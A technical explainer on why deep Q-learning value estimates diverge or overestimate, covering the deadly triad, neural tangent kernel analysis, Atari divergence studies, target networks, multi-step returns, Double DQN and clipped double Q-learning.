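A learned Q-function can exceed every possible return even in an environment where all rewards are 0. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) showed this with two states and one adjustable weight. State A always leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. There is only one action, and both true values are 0. The approximator estimates $w$ for A and $2w$ for B, so $w = 0$ represents both values exactly.

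### How a single weight grows without limit

In the simplest version of the example, which van Hasselt and colleagues describe, training updates only the value of A. The target for A is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$ and the current estimate is $w$, so with step size $\alpha$ the update is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, every update moves $w$ further from 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting weight of 1, the target for A is 1.8, so the first update raises A's estimate from 1 to 1.08. The same weight sets B's estimate, which rises from 2 to 2.16 and raises the next target to 1.944. The gap between target and estimate therefore grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200.

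This growth requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together. With a table instead of a shared weight, B's entry would stay at 2 and A's would settle at 1.8. Both would be wrong, but neither would keep growing. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of 0, and each update would shrink $w$.

The data are off-policy because an agent in this environment would leave A after one step and spend the rest of its time in B. An update at B changes $w$ by $-4\alpha(1-\gamma)w$, which moves it towards 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an update at A adds $0.8\alpha w$ and an update at B removes $0.4\alpha w$, so the weight shrinks only if the data contain more than two visits to B for each visit to A. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 25 visits to B for each visit to A. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works out a case with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 99%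 of the data from A. The weight then grows at a rate of 0.97 times the step size, only slightly less than the 0.98 for data with no visits to B.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version gives both states equal weight and fits $w$ to the targets by least squares in each round. Each round therefore multiplies $w$ by $\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma$, so $w$ grows if $\gamma$ is above 5/6. Value estimates can diverge even when the data include every state, if the proportions are wrong.

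Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, showed that algorithms that converge when values are stored in a table can become unstable with even a linear approximator. In his best-known example, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy being learned. When the states are sampled uniformly, rather than as that policy would visit them, the weights grow without bound. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The survey contrasts Baird's example with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, which used an approximator and bootstrapping but learned from its own current play.

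Deep Q-learning has all three ingredients, and its replay buffer makes the data more off-policy by mixing transitions from many past policies. But a network has many more adjustable parameters than the example's single weight, and van Hasselt and colleagues showed how this can help by adding one learnable number $u$ to the example. The estimates became $w(1+u)$ for A and $w(2+u)$ for B, and both states were updated equally often. The values rose sharply, then fell back to 0. Raising $u$ brings the two estimates closer to equal, and once B's estimate is less than $1/\gamma$ times A's, the target for A falls below A's estimate.

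### What one update does to all the other values

Joshua Achiam, Ethan Knight and Pieter Abbeel extended this reasoning to neural networks in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019). They asked how one gradient step changes the whole Q-function, including the values of states and actions outside the batch. For a small step and a finite number of state-action pairs, the answer is approximately

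$$\Delta Q \approx \alpha\, K D\, (\mathcal{T}Q - Q).$$

The last factor is the target error at every state-action pair, and it contains the bootstrapped values. $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each pair's share of the training data. $K$, the neural tangent kernel, describes generalisation. Its entry for two pairs is the dot product of the gradients of their Q-values with respect to the network's weights, so it measures how much an update at one pair moves the value of the other.

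In the example with A and B, the gradients are 1 and 2. With $w = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and data only from A, the formula becomes

$$\Delta Q \approx \alpha \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \alpha \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

B's estimate is 0.2 above its own target, but $D$ removes that error from the update because B is not in the data. $K$ then doubles A's error and applies it to B, which raises B's estimate.

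For a table, $K$ is the identity matrix, and the update is a contraction if the data contain every pair and the step size is small enough. Achiam and colleagues proved that with a fixed $K$, as in a linear approximator, the update remains a contraction if the step size is small and, for every pair $i$,

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j \ne i} |K_{ij}|\,\rho_j \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of pair $i$ in the data. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the combined influence of all the other pairs on a value can be at most 1/199 of the influence of its own updates. Hardly any useful network would satisfy this, since generalising between similar states is the reason for using one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it does not mean that training will diverge.

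The analysis suggests four ways for training to fail:

1. The learning rate is so high that the first-order approximation breaks down, and the updates no longer have much to do with the Bellman equation.
2. The approximation holds, but the steps overshoot their targets by enough to enlarge the error.
3. The network generalises too strongly, so an update at one pair moves many other values that should have stayed put.
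4. Some pairs are missing or rare in the data. Generalisation alone sets their values, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors to other pairs.

Lowering the learning rate is the obvious response to the first two failures, but it does not fix the third. In the example with A and B, a smaller step only slows the growth. The failures can also make each other worse. If the network generalises little, the values of missing pairs would stay near their initial values, which makes the targets inaccurate but stable. Strong generalisation may raise those values along with the rest, and the higher values then enter the targets and push everything up again.

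Achiam and colleagues also measured $K$ in freshly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Off-diagonal entries became larger relative to the diagonal as networks got deeper, but width had no clear effect. Networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), the usual choice, commonly generalised most strongly, while those with sine units generalised much less. In TD3, sine units brought the actual changes in Q-values closer to the intended ones, as the theory predicts. But the agents generally performed worse, perhaps because the researchers kept settings that others had tuned for ReLU. So the kernel can help predict how an architecture will respond to an update, but it would be a poor basis for choosing an architecture.

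The kernel also changes during training, and much of the theory applies only to extremely wide networks, where the kernel stays almost constant. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) derives an exact formula for how the value function evolves in ReLU networks of infinite width. In its experiments, learning was stable and needed fewer samples than standard deep Q-learning.

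### How often deep Q-networks diverge

In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens on Atari games. They used 336 settings, covering every combination of four bootstrap targets, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, for more than 57,000 runs. Value estimates never became unbounded, which they defined as numerical overflow, but soft divergence, with estimates above 100, was common.

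Value estimates grew beyond any possible return in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets from the current network. The rate was about 10% with double Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. Its usual form evaluates the action with the target network, so it both corrects for overestimation and uses slower-moving values. An inverse version, which chooses the action with the target network and evaluates it with the current one, keeps only the correction. Its rate was 33%, so both changes seem to help.

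The other factors had these effects:

| Factor | Algorithm | Soft divergence at the low end | Soft divergence at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | Q-learning | 94% | 21% |
| Network size, from small to large | Q-learning | 53% | 67% |
| Strength of prioritised replay, from none to strongest | Q-learning | 52% | 77% |
| Strength of prioritised replay, from none to strongest | Double Q-learning | 2% | 23% |

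Prioritised replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often, which shifts the data further from what the current policy would visit. The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but with plain Q-learning they diverged more. With double Q-learning, the divergence rate stayed near 10% at every network size. The larger networks also played better, so shrinking the network is a bad way to stabilise training.

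Agents that showed soft divergence usually scored low, but some Q-learning agents with value estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, too short to reach the best possible scores, so the divergence rates mostly describe early training.

In 2019, Fu and colleagues found a much lower rate on small problems with exact solutions, where only 0.9% of their runs with function approximation diverged. This figure is not directly comparable with the 61% rate on Atari, because they counted a run as divergent only when its Q-values grew to more than ten times the optimal ones. Their algorithms also always fitted the network to frozen targets, like those a target network provides, while the 61% comes from training without a target network.

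### Small networks and narrow data

Small networks often ended far from their own best fit to $Q^*$. Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a bootstrapped network has to represent every intermediate Q-function on the way to the solution as well as the solution itself. A small network may be able to fit $Q^*$ fairly well but not the functions that come before it.

These fitting errors can build up over rounds. If no round misses its targets by more than $\delta$ at any state and action, a standard bound limits the final error to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a fitting error of 0.1 per round can become a value error of 10. The value error cannot grow without limit as long as the fitting error stays bounded. In the example with A and B, the fitting error grows along with $w$, so the bound does not rule out unlimited growth.

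Fu and colleagues then tested two common explanations for instability, that the targets keep moving and that the data keep changing. They slowed the targets by mixing each new target with the old estimate. In most cases this just delayed learning, and full updates gave the best final policies. Only their two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, did slightly better with slow targets. How much the data distribution changed between rounds had little relation to the agent's returns. Prioritised weighting caused the largest changes but still performed well.

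The spread of training weight over states and actions mattered more. Uniform weights, a mixture of all past policies, and prioritised weights gave the highest returns for networks of every size, ahead of data from the current policy alone. On-policy data solved the problem in the example with A and B because they keep a linear approximator stable, but they don't necessarily cover the states that a better policy would need. A replay buffer covers more of those states, and Fu and colleagues found that it also reduced overfitting.

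These comparisons gave the algorithm every state and changed only how the states were weighted. In a more realistic test with sampled data and a replay buffer, the researchers measured returns as a fraction of the optimal policy's. With 64 units per layer, reweighting the buffer towards uniform coverage gave 0.25, hardly better than the 0.23 without reweighting. On-policy weights gave 0.39 and standard prioritised replay gave 0.49. A new method, which favours large errors but keeps the average features close to the buffer's, gave 0.51. Reweighting a narrow buffer cannot add states the agent never visited, so broad coverage has to come from the data the agent gathers.

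### Target networks

If the largest Q-value diverges, a target network is the first remedy to try, because it adds little computation and most deep Q-learning code already includes one. In the example with A and B, it holds the target for A at $2\gamma\bar w$ however much $w$ changes, where $\bar w$ is the frozen copy of the weight.

The growth resumes when the copy updates. Fu and colleagues consider the case in which training fits $w$ completely to the frozen target before each of these updates. Each update then multiplies the weight by $2\gamma$, or 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Van Hasselt and colleagues also note that a target network only slows the divergence in this example. In the Atari experiments, target networks made soft divergence much rarer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to replay and target networks, which make learning stable enough in practice but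 don't remove the underlying instability.

Updating the target network less often gives the Q-network more time to correct bad values before they spread, but it also slows the spread of correct ones. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit outweighs the delay mainly for small networks.

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a form of linear Q-learning that combines a target network with truncation, which clips the estimates to a fixed range. The method is provably stable. Halving the error that isn't due to the approximator takes four times as many samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Clipping keeps the estimates in range but doesn't make them accurate, and an estimate that stays at the limit for much of training is still a sign of divergence.

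### Longer returns

An $n$-step target adds up $n$ observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_n, a').$$

In an $n$-step target, the bootstrapped value has weight $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. The target for state A is $2\gamma^n w$, so the growth stops once $\gamma^n$ drops below 1/2. This requires $n$ to be at least 7 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at least 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

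The Atari agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so using ten-step returns only reduces the weight of the bootstrapped value to about 0.90. Yet the rate of soft divergence for Q-learning fell from 94% to 21%, which the smaller weight alone seems unlikely to explain. Another likely reason is that consecutive frames are almost identical inputs to the network, so raising the value estimate for one state also raises the estimate for the next. The state ten steps later is often different enough that its estimate is less affected.

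The highest-scoring of the 336 settings used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and plain Q-learning without a target network. Longer returns can therefore be worth trying even when a target network already keeps the value estimates under control.

The main drawback of multi-step targets is a new source of error. The rewards they sum come from actions the agent took while gathering data, which may be worse than its current choices. Suppose the agent in the three-state corridor once took "far" and then "quit". A one-step target for "far" uses the best estimated action in the corridor and can approach the correct value of 1.62. A two-step target from the same episode is 0, because it includes the "quit". Longer returns also contain more random noise.

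### Normalisation and training without a target network

Normalisation rescales the outputs of a network layer so that their size stays roughly constant. Unlike target networks and longer returns, it changes the generalisation matrix $K$. To see why this might help, suppose the last layer computes a value as $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the previous layer's output, normalised to length 1 in every state. An update with TD error $\delta$ changes the weights by $\alpha\delta\,\phi(s)$. This changes the estimate for $s$ by $\alpha\delta$ and the estimate for the next state $s'$ by $\alpha\delta\,\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')$. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1, so when the estimate for $s$ rises, its target rises by at most $\gamma$ times as much, and the gap between them shrinks.

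In the example with A and B, the features have lengths 1 and 2, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the target rises 1.8 times as fast as the estimate. This argument applies to one transition at a time, with fixed features. In a real network, updates on other transitions interfere and the features change during training, so normalisation reduces the risk of divergence but does not eliminate it.

Normalisation has been most useful for training without a target network. Achiam and colleagues point to CrossNorm, a 2019 method that did this on continuous-control tasks by carefully applying batch normalisation. PQN, introduced in 2024, combines normalisation with multi-step targets and parallel copies of the environment, so normalisation alone can't explain its success. The parallel copies supply fresh data from the current policy, which makes the learning less off-policy.

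Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, PreQN, corrects for $K$. For each batch, it computes the part of $K$ that links the batch's transitions and uses it to adjust the TD errors so that the estimates in the batch change almost as separate table entries would. It then shrinks the step until the actual changes align closely with the intended ones. PreQN ran without a target network on five simulated robots. It outperformed the standard algorithms TD3 and soft actor-critic on some and did worse on others, and it was more than 50% slower than soft actor-critic.

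With ReLU networks, PreQN still diverged occasionally. The correction covers only the transitions in the current batch, so an update can still disturb values outside it. A lower learning rate stopped the divergence but noticeably reduced performance.

### Changing the loss

The most drastic remedy is to replace the update rule. A standard Q-learning step treats the target as a constant, so it doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed loss, and nothing forces it to settle. Baird's residual gradient method instead minimises the squared Bellman error directly. For state A, the loss is $\tfrac12(2\gamma w - w)^2$, and the update becomes

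$$\Delta w = -\alpha\,(2\gamma-1)^2\,w,$$

which shrinks $w$ for every $\gamma$ except exactly 1/2. Baird proved that the method converges, but also found that it can be very slow. State B shows why. An ordinary update at B shrinks $w$ at a rate of $4(1-\gamma)$, while the residual gradient shrinks it at $4(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is a hundred times slower. Baird therefore also proposed mixtures of the two updates, which keep the guarantee and recover much of the speed.

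If the environment is random, an unbiased gradient needs two independent next states for the same state and action, and ordinary experience provides only one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the method can also converge to different values from those of standard Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues' results on noisy data also count against it. A loss that is sure to converge therefore stops estimates from exploding but may leave them wrong, which is a good reason to try it last.

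### When training has no solution to settle on

These remedies assume that there are suitable values for training to reach. For linear approximators, those values would have to solve the projected Bellman equation, and a small change to the two-state example shows how it can fail to have a solution. Let the transition from A to B give a reward $r$, and let B offer two actions with estimated values $2w$ and $w/2$. If this transition is the only one in the data and $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation is

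$$w = r + 0.9\,\max(2w,\ w/2).$$

With $r = 1$, the right-hand side is larger than $w$ for every $w$, so there is no solution and training raises the weight forever. With $r = -1$, there are two solutions, 1.25 and about −1.82. A weight that starts above 1.25 grows without limit, and one that starts below it ends at about −1.82. Lowering the step size or slowing the target network would not create a solution in the first case or remove the extra one in the second.

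Mehta and Meyn give the general condition for approximators with one weight and non-negative features, when a fixed policy gathers the data. The condition compares two quantities. The first is $\gamma$ times the average product of the current feature and the largest feature available at the next step, and the second is the average squared feature. If the first is smaller, the equation has one solution and training is stable. If it is larger, there can be two solutions or none. In the example, the first is 1.8 and the second is 1, so the condition fails. In one of Mehta and Meyn's own examples, changing the cost of an action from 10 to −10 reduced the number of solutions from two to none.

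Value estimates are less likely to grow without limit if the agent's exploration follows its current estimates. In *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Meyn proved that with linear features and a smoothed form of $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, the equation has a solution and the weights stay bounded if $\epsilon$ is small enough. An agent that overrates an action will then tend to take it, and the resulting data help correct the estimate. The theorem guarantees only that the bound is finite, so the estimates may still exceed the largest possible return. It also does not show that the weights converge. A single weight does converge, according to Mehta and Meyn, but two might cycle forever.

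They also constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which the approximator can represent the true Q-function exactly. Under nearly greedy exploration, the projected equation still has two solutions. At the wrong one, the greedy action in one state has a true cost of 4.94, while the other action has a true cost of 2.92. When the researchers ran Q-learning 500 times from a point between the two solutions, about half the runs ended at each. With completely random exploration, the correct solution was the only one. The stability theorem would lead one to expect the opposite, and the researchers have no theory to explain the result.

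Someone logging the largest Q-value would not have noticed the wrong solution, because its estimates are stable and of a plausible size. Mehta and Meyn recommend training several times, using rollouts to estimate each resulting policy's performance, and keeping the best one.

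## Overestimation caused by taking the maximum

Stable value estimates can still be too high, because each Q-learning target contains the maximum of several noisy estimates. An action is more likely to have the highest estimate if the network overestimates its value. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a prime source of the failures researchers met when combining reinforcement learning with function approximation.

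### Why the maximum is too high on average

Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the estimate for action $a$ in some state. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the largest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action. The same must hold on average, including for the action with the highest expected estimate, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(a)\big].$$

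The expected value of the highest estimate equals the highest expected value only if the same action always has the highest estimate. Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions that average is 0.56, and with the 18 actions of the full Atari controller it is 1.82.

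Thrun and Schwartz worked out the case of errors spread uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If $m$ actions have equal true values, the target is too high by an average of

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The highest of $m$ points drawn uniformly at random from an interval lies, on average, $m/(m+1)$ of the way along it. On an interval from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, that position is $-\epsilon + 2\epsilon m/(m+1)$, which simplifies to $\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. For ten actions and $\epsilon = 1$, the maximum is too high by about 0.82 on average.

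The bias is largest when the actions have equal true values. If one action is better than all the others by more than $2\epsilon$, these errors cannot change which estimate is highest, and the bias disappears. The bias therefore depends on the action gap, the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions.

Errors that aren't random also cause overestimation. van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if $m$ actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. They also fitted polynomials to noise-free values of ten equally good actions, using a different set of sampled states for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched all the samples but was less accurate between them. The overestimation got worse, so a larger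 network won't necessarily reduce it.

### How the bias builds up

Each bootstrapped target passes on the bias of the next state's estimates and adds some of its own. Suppose that taking the maximum adds $\beta$ on average in every state. An action that ends the episode has no bias, because its target is just the reward. An action one step earlier has a bias of $\gamma\beta$, and an action $k$ steps earlier has a bias of

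$$\gamma\beta + \gamma^2\beta + \dots + \gamma^k\beta \;=\; \gamma\beta\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

A small bias from each maximum can accumulate into a very large one. With ten tied actions in every state, standard normal errors and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is 1.5 after one step, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred. It approaches a limit of 152, even if every reward is 0. This calculation assumes ties everywhere and fresh errors of the same size at each step, so a real network would usually accumulate less bias.

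### When the bias changes the agent's choice

An equal bias for every action is harmless. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. But the bias is usually uneven, because states differ in how noisy their estimates are, how close their actions are in value, and how far they are from the end of the episode.

A two-state problem from *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) can illustrate the harm. In the first state, "stay" gives a reward of 1.1 and keeps the agent there, while "leave" gives 1 and leads to the second state. The second state has two actions, which both give 1 and lead back to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each new estimate has a uniform error between −1 and 1.

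The two actions in the second state are tied, so by Thrun and Schwartz's formula the maximum adds an average of 1/3 there at every update. The value of that state settles at 133.3 instead of 100. In the first state, both actions have estimates of about 133, and "stay" is ahead by only 0.2 instead of 10. The errors then give leaving the higher estimate about 40% of the time. Leaving looks almost as good as staying because the maximum adds the most value to the state where the choice doesn't matter.

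Some exploration methods deliberately raise the value estimates of actions the agent has rarely tried. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish overestimation from this optimism because overestimation appears only after updates, when the agent already has data about the action. Overestimation therefore doesn't direct the agent to where it has the most to learn.

### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the same estimate both selects an action and sets its value. van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated these two jobs. The agent keeps two tables, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and after each transition picks one of them at random to update. If it picks $Q_1$, the update has three steps:

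1. Find the action $a^*$ with the highest value in $Q_1(s',\cdot)$.
2. Look up the value of that action in the other table, $Q_2(s',a^*)$.
3. Move $Q_1(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\, Q_2(s',a^*)$.

If the agent picks $Q_2$, the tables swap roles. Each transition updates only one table, so the two have different errors. An action whose value is too high in $Q_1$ by chance is no more likely than any other to have too high a value in $Q_2$. With ten actions all worth 0, the value in step 2 averages 0 instead of 1.54. Double Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ under the same conditions as tabular Q-learning.

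### Double DQN

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to deep networks in 2015 with a very small change. In Double DQN the current network selects the next action and the existing target network supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')\big).$$

In the three-state corridor, suppose the current network gives "on" the highest value, while the target network gives 1.5 for "on" and an incorrect 1.7 for "quit". DQN's target for "far" is then 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, while Double DQN's is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

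Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its actual returns, and its training was more stable. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over the 49 games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN. Both used settings that Mnih's group had tuned for DQN, so the comparison if anything favored DQN.

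Reducing overestimation helped overall, but not in every game. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games.

### Why Double DQN still overestimates

The target network is an old copy of the current network, so the two share many of their errors. Immediately after each copy, they are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore tripled the time between copies in a tuned version of Double DQN. Nagarajan and colleagues still found overestimation in nearly every game with this longer interval.

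Deep Double Q-learning, an algorithm first posted in 2025, trains two Q-functions that share all hidden layers but have separate output layers. Each trains on its own batch of 32 transitions from a shared replay buffer. To update the first Q-function, the algorithm selects the next action with the first Q-function's target network and takes that action's value from the second's target network. The agent chooses its actions using the average of the two Q-functions.

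Nagarajan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the tuned Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. The algorithm performed better on 47 games and overestimated less on 42. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher, but it took 11% longer to train.

The new algorithm also updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, and this difference alone could explain the results. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on 11 games by doubling the new algorithm's update rate. Its scores got worse, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's update rate did not improve its scores, so the second Q-function seems to matter.

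They then varied how much the two Q-functions had in common:

| Design | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hidden layers, separate output layers | 31% higher | Usually too high, but less than Double DQN |
| Shared image-processing layers only | 32% higher | Lower, often negative |
| Two fully separate networks | 23% higher | Lowest, often negative |

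Giving each Q-function its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further. It also reduced the scores, slightly when the Q-functions shared layers and substantially when their networks were fully separate. The design with the most independent estimates, which is closest to the 2010 algorithm, therefore did not score best. Shared layers learn from both batches, and this benefit seems to outweigh the bias that remains.

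### The minimum of two critics

For continuous actions, the usual correction is clipped double Q-learning, which Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced in 2018 as part of TD3. A policy network proposes the next action $a'$, and two Q-functions, called critics, both evaluate it. The smaller value goes into a single target,

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big),$$

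and both critics train towards it on the same batch. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this is quite different from double Q-learning, in which the two Q-functions have different targets and different data.

The three estimators can be compared on small examples. Suppose that both Q-functions have independent standard normal errors and that the policy always proposes the first one's favourite action. The estimated value of the next state is then, on average:

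| Next state | True value | Maximum of one Q-function | Double estimate | Minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, all worth 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Two actions, worth 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates almost exactly cancels the overestimation when ten actions have equal value. With only two actions of different value, the minimum underestimates by 0.58, nearly three times the overestimation it was meant to correct. In practice the two critics share their data and targets, so their errors are correlated and the minimum lowers the estimate by less than it would if the errors were independent.

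### The price of correction

The double estimate is too low in the second example because noise sometimes makes the first Q-function choose the wrong action. The second Q-function then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's value, which is lower than the best action's value. In this example, the first Q-function chooses the wrong action 24% of the time, and the double estimate is 0.24 too low.

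This underestimation can sustain itself. Ren and colleagues applied double Q-learning to the problem with "stay" and "leave" and looked for values that one noisy update leaves unchanged on average. They found three solutions for the first state:

| Value of the first state | How often the agent prefers "stay" |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

Only the last solution is optimal. At the first, "stay" appears worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26 and "leave" is worth 100. Errors of up to 1 in each estimate often outweigh this difference of 0.26, so the agent chooses "leave" 38% of the time. An agent that leaves this often earns 100.16 on average, so the low estimate matches its actual return. If the estimate starts above 101.16, the updates move it towards 110 on average, and if it starts below, they move it towards 100.16.

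Errors can push the estimate over the threshold by chance, but this may take a very long time. Ren and colleagues ran the problem 1,000 times with normally distributed errors, and nearly a third of the runs had not reached the optimal solution after 200,000 iterations. They also showed that clipped double Q-learning has several solutions in a slightly modified problem. It is not known whether ordinary Q-learning can have more than one solution under this kind of noise.

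Double Q-learning is still preferable to the uncorrected maximum here. As calculated above, the uncorrected maximum leads to a preference for "stay" only about 60% of the time, which is slightly worse than double Q-learning's worst solution, and it has no optimal solution.

Ren and colleagues address this by setting a lower bound on the target. They merge states that look alike at low resolution, solve the resulting small problem as a table, and use the higher of the table's value and the usual double estimate. In the two-state problem, a lower bound of 100.5 was enough to stop the agent from getting stuck, although the true value is 110. On Atari, the bound improved both learning speed and final scores. Clipped double Q-learning hardly improved on Double DQN by itself, but it did in most games once the bound was added. The bound can also cause overestimation if the table merges states that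 actually differ.

### When a reward raises its own target

The derivations so far treat errors as noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a systematic source of overestimation, which they call the self-reinforcing trap, in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. Suppose action $a$ earns a positive reward and leads to a state $s'$ that closely resembles $s$. Raising the estimate for $a$ in $s$ also raises it in $s'$, because the network represents the two states similarly. The maximum in $s'$ then tends to select $a$ again, which raises the target for $a$ in $s$.

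If the two estimates move together, repeated updates on this transition push the estimate toward $r/(1-\gamma)$, the solution of $Q = r + \gamma Q$. For a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100, which is also the largest possible return when rewards are clipped to 1, so a check against that limit would not detect the overestimate.

In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues counted how often the next action with the highest estimated value was the same as the action just taken. The two matched consistently more often than expected by chance. This is suggestive evidence, but repeating an action is often correct when two frames are almost identical, for instance when the player is walking down a corridor.

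Their remedy, which excludes the previous action from the maximum whenever the reward was positive, is a better test. It clearly improved scores in Alien, but made little difference or was slightly harmful in three other games. As they suggest, the trap may therefore matter mainly in games with frequent rewards. The remedy also wrongly lowers the target whenever repeating the action really is best.

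Chen and colleagues add an adaptive cap on the targets, based on the agent's own results. They let the agent play greedily, compute the discounted return from every step of the episode, and use the largest return as the cap. This cap can be much tighter than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, but it depends on how well the agent already plays. In the corridor, an agent that always takes "near" has a largest return of 1. If only greedy episodes set the cap, the estimate for the final "on" could not rise above 1, so the estimate for "far" would be limited to 0.81, below that for "near".

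Their full algorithm had the highest median score among the methods they compared on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of experience per game. The algorithm also includes an ensemble of networks and resets of overgrown layers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of either correction.

### Long horizons

Because bias accumulates over bootstrapped steps, it should be worst in tasks that need many steps. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end.

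One experiment compared DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on combination locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered the whole lock. The optimal values are the same, but the longer targets need 64 times fewer bootstrapped steps. TD errors were similar, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

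Taking the maximum is probably not the main cause in this experiment. A wrong action at state 1,000 of the lock sets the agent back about 1,000 steps, so small errors there cannot change which action looks best. The two actions are close in value only near the start. Ordinary fitting errors, which bootstrapping also passes from state to state, better explain the growth along the lock.

Park and colleagues then trained standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using a fixed dataset of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, with no further exploration. None solved all four, even with a network of 591 million parameters. The most direct evidence that bootstrapping was the cause comes from two agents that differed only in the length of their targets. Multi-step targets substantially improved results on many of the tasks and raised the level at which performance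 stopped improving.

Bootstrapping was not the only obstacle. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, it was difficult to achieve any success without also splitting the policy into one part that sets intermediate goals and another that reaches them. Longer tasks also tend to have many more possible states, so even a billion transitions may cover them thinly. Park and colleagues checked coverage by showing that data from the same script sufficed for versions with fewer objects, which is some evidence of adequate coverage but doesn't establish it for the full tasks.

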